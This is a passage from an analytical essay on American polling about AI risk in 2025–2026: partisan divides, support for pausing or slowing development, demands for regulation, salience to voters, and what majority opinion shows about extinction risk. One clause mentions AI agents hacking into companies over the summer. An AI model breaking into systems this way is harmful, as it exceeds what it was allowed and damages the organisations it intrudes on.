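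The parties did disagree about whether AI was good for society. In a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos on 9–13 October, 63% of Democrats called it bad and 51% of Republicans saw it as beneficial, according to KFBK News Radio's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). A Republican could think AI is useful and still want the government to keep it under control.

The University of Pennsylvania political scientist Matt Levendusky called the lack of partisan polarization on AI "particularly striking" in comments on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March. He would have had less reason to say so by October, but the surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show exactly when the parties moved apart. Trump's enthusiasm for AI is an obvious possible cause, but YouGov's figures for conservatives show little sign that it made Republicans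 much less afraid of extinction.

### Does the public want a pause?

Politico's respondents preferred a pause to continued development, but the poll did not offer a slowdown as an option. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, which amounts to a pause, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS had already headlined the poll it published on 18 September with a similar finding, that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

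Support for a pause was 48% when people weren't offered a slowdown, and 30% in Quinnipiac's poll, which offered one. If the two samples were comparable, about 18 points of the 47% who chose to slow down came from people who would otherwise have chosen a pause, and the other 29 came from people who would otherwise have chosen continued development or neither answer. Quinnipiac's wording may also have lowered support, since "stop" sounds harsher than "pause."

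Lange reported a simpler question from the September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults. Fifty-five percent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. Many people say they are unsure when a pollster makes that easy. A majority favored a slowdown even if the undecided are counted as opponents, but Quinnipiac found much higher support, 77%, for slowing or stopping.

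A survey can also produce a majority for a pause. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that Max Tegmark co-founded, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both. Some may have wanted a pause now and slow development afterwards, but many were probably agreeing with any proposal that sounded cautious. A legislator would learn more from a question that makes people choose between the two.

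A Fox News poll had an even more lopsided result, according to Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Eight in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks of AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China. Hardly anyone is against being careful, and a company could claim to be careful while developing AI as fast as it can.

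Together, the polls show much more support for the slowdown that Amodei asked for than for the pause that Sanders wanted. They don't show how much slower people wanted development to be. One respondent might have wanted an extra month of testing before each release, and another no stronger models for five years.

### Do voters demand action from Congress?

The 63% figure is only indirect evidence of this. Other pollsters asked about government directly and found larger majorities. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer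 about competing with China.

It is easy to tell a pollster that guardrails are important, so questions that mention a downside are more informative. Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 86% were in favor and 9% opposed. Trump's main argument against regulation was that China would overtake the United States, but in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it was more important for the country to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

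The one-page summary *Trump and AI* reports a similar result from 15–16 September, when 76% of likely voters put safety first and 12% put innovation first. The summary does not name the pollster, but it was almost certainly the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that published detailed tables for a poll with the same number of likely voters, 1,007. AIPI had an interest in showing support for safety, but its result is close to the one from Reuters/Ipsos, which had no such interest. The summary also reports that most Republicans put safety first, but only 28% thought that Trump did.

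The October Reuters/Ipsos poll was closest to what politicians claimed about Congress. It ran for six days to Monday 5 October, so it began just after Trump and the technology executives signed their voluntary accord. Fifty-seven percent of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought Trump's administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Most also wanted the government to write new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

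So most voters did want action, as they had months before Politico's poll. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a Fox News poll from May, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent. The combined 77% is close to the 80% that Senator Kelly used in his speech.

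Voters had little confidence in either the AI companies or the federal government to carry out their wishes. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a problem for an accord that relies on those leaders to police themselves. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reported a Fox News poll from early 2026 in which 63% of respondents lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Many people evidently wanted the government to act but doubted that it would do so well.

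That 63% is unrelated to Politico's, and it is one of several that someone searching for the figure could confuse with it. In CNN's poll, 63% of Republicans thought the government had not done enough to regulate AI, and in the ABC News poll, 63% of Democrats thought AI was bad for society. A careless writer could easily turn CNN's result into "63% of Republicans fear that AI will destroy humanity." Only Politico's figure is about AI destroying humanity, and it describes all adults.

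### How much did it matter to voters?

A voter can want a law without caring enough about it to change their vote. Politicians often pay more attention to an issue's salience, meaning its importance compared with other issues, than to the size of a majority. In The Argument's June poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

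Since 27% thought extinction likely, that leaves only about 2% of voters who also put AI among their top two issues. The other 4% who put it there did not think extinction likely, so most of them presumably had another reason, such as jobs. About 7% of the people who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes these estimates rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to how highly a voter ranked AI as an issue.

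This may be because people think extinction is far off, or that no politician can prevent it. They may also have told the pollster that it was likely without thinking about it much. Otherwise their priorities would seem irrational, because nothing else on a voter's list would matter if everyone were dead. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, said his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the "Terminator" films, in which robots try to kill everyone, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

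In CNN's late-September poll, nearly two-thirds of registered voters said that AI and data centers would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. Most of the apparent rise from 6% comes from the way the questions were asked. CNN's respondents could rate every issue as extremely important, while The Argument's had to choose only two issues. CNN also combined AI with data centers, so its total includes people who were mainly worried about their electricity bills.

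Two polls from the spring show how large this effect can be. On 28 May, Fox News published its finding that 77% of registered voters considered AI regulation extremely or very urgent. The Argument started its own poll of registered voters the next day, and they ranked the issue below nearly everything else. Almost nobody could have changed their mind in between.

AI may well have become more salient over the summer, when AI agents were hacking into companies and AI developers were asking for a slowdown. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news about that request. To measure the change, someone would have to repeat The Argument's question. In October, 84% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatened American workers, more than said so of large corporations or illegal immigration. But that compares how many people saw each as a threat, not how much each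 one mattered to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is well known for warning about AI, said after that poll that AI was an important consideration but was not, and should not be, most Americans' top issue.

The midterm elections of 3 November could not settle the question either. Data centers were prominent in some major races, but someone who votes against a candidate with ties to a data center may not be thinking about extinction. A voter who cared only about AI would also have had trouble choosing a party. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Two weeks later ABC News and its partners found 26% for the Democrats, 19% for the Republicans and about half for neither. Even when voters care a lot about an issue, few switch parties over it if they see no difference between the two. Levendusky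 had predicted in the spring that either party could gain by convincing the public that it had the right approach, but by October neither had done so.

Voters can quickly come to care more about an issue. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the June poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make them care more about AI. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it in 2022. An AI disaster might likewise turn a widely held but weak opinion into one that decides elections. Jain did not predict this, and said that anyone who claimed to know the political implications was lying.

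### What can public opinion show about the risk itself?

None of these polls measured the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Josh Marshall cautioned that majority opinion is a poor guide to reality on this subject, and it may be no guide at all.

There is a mathematical argument that it could be. The eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet considered a group of people who each answer a yes-or-no question. If each is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently, a large majority is very likely to be right. If each of 2,064 people had a 51% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 80% of the time. With a 55% chance each, the majority would almost never be wrong.

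Neither condition holds here. Few Americans can judge the risk for themselves, so there is no reason to think the average person is more likely to be right than wrong. Their mistakes are not independent either, since most of them had followed the same news. If 2,064 people all repeat what Amodei believes, their majority is no more reliable than Amodei. The answers' sensitivity to wording is another reason for doubt. People who have thought hard about the risk should be able to give consistent answers, but so far the share of Americans who seem to fear extinction has ranged from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters.

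A sceptic can therefore reject the 63% as evidence about AI. By the same reasoning, a poll in which 63% of Americans agreed with Trump that the danger was a hoax would not have shown that he was right.

There is a case for heeding the public even if it is wrong about the technology. Suppose Hubinger's estimate is correct and the chance of extinction within a decade is a little over 10%. Whether to accept that chance in return for better medicine and faster economic growth is a question about values, and AI researchers have no special authority on it. Extinction would kill everyone, while the profits from the race would go mostly to a few companies and their investors. In a democracy, that is a strong reason to give the public a say in how much risk those companies may take.

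The questions that included a trade-off are the best evidence of what the public would say. Large majorities preferred safety standards to speed, and safe development to staying ahead of other countries. When Politico asked about the size of the risk, it did not ask people what they would give up to reduce it.

Support for regulation does not come only from people who fear extinction. In Quinnipiac's results, 25% of Americans were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, about AI threatening human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards. Even if everyone in the other 75% supported the standards, at least 11% of Americans must have supported them without being worried about survival, which is more than two-fifths of the unworried. This weakens the sceptic's best reply, which is that if people want AI to slow down only because films and frightened researchers have misled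 them, a responsible leader should correct them instead of obeying them. A senator who persuaded every American that extinction was impossible would probably still face a public that wanted the companies to meet safety standards.
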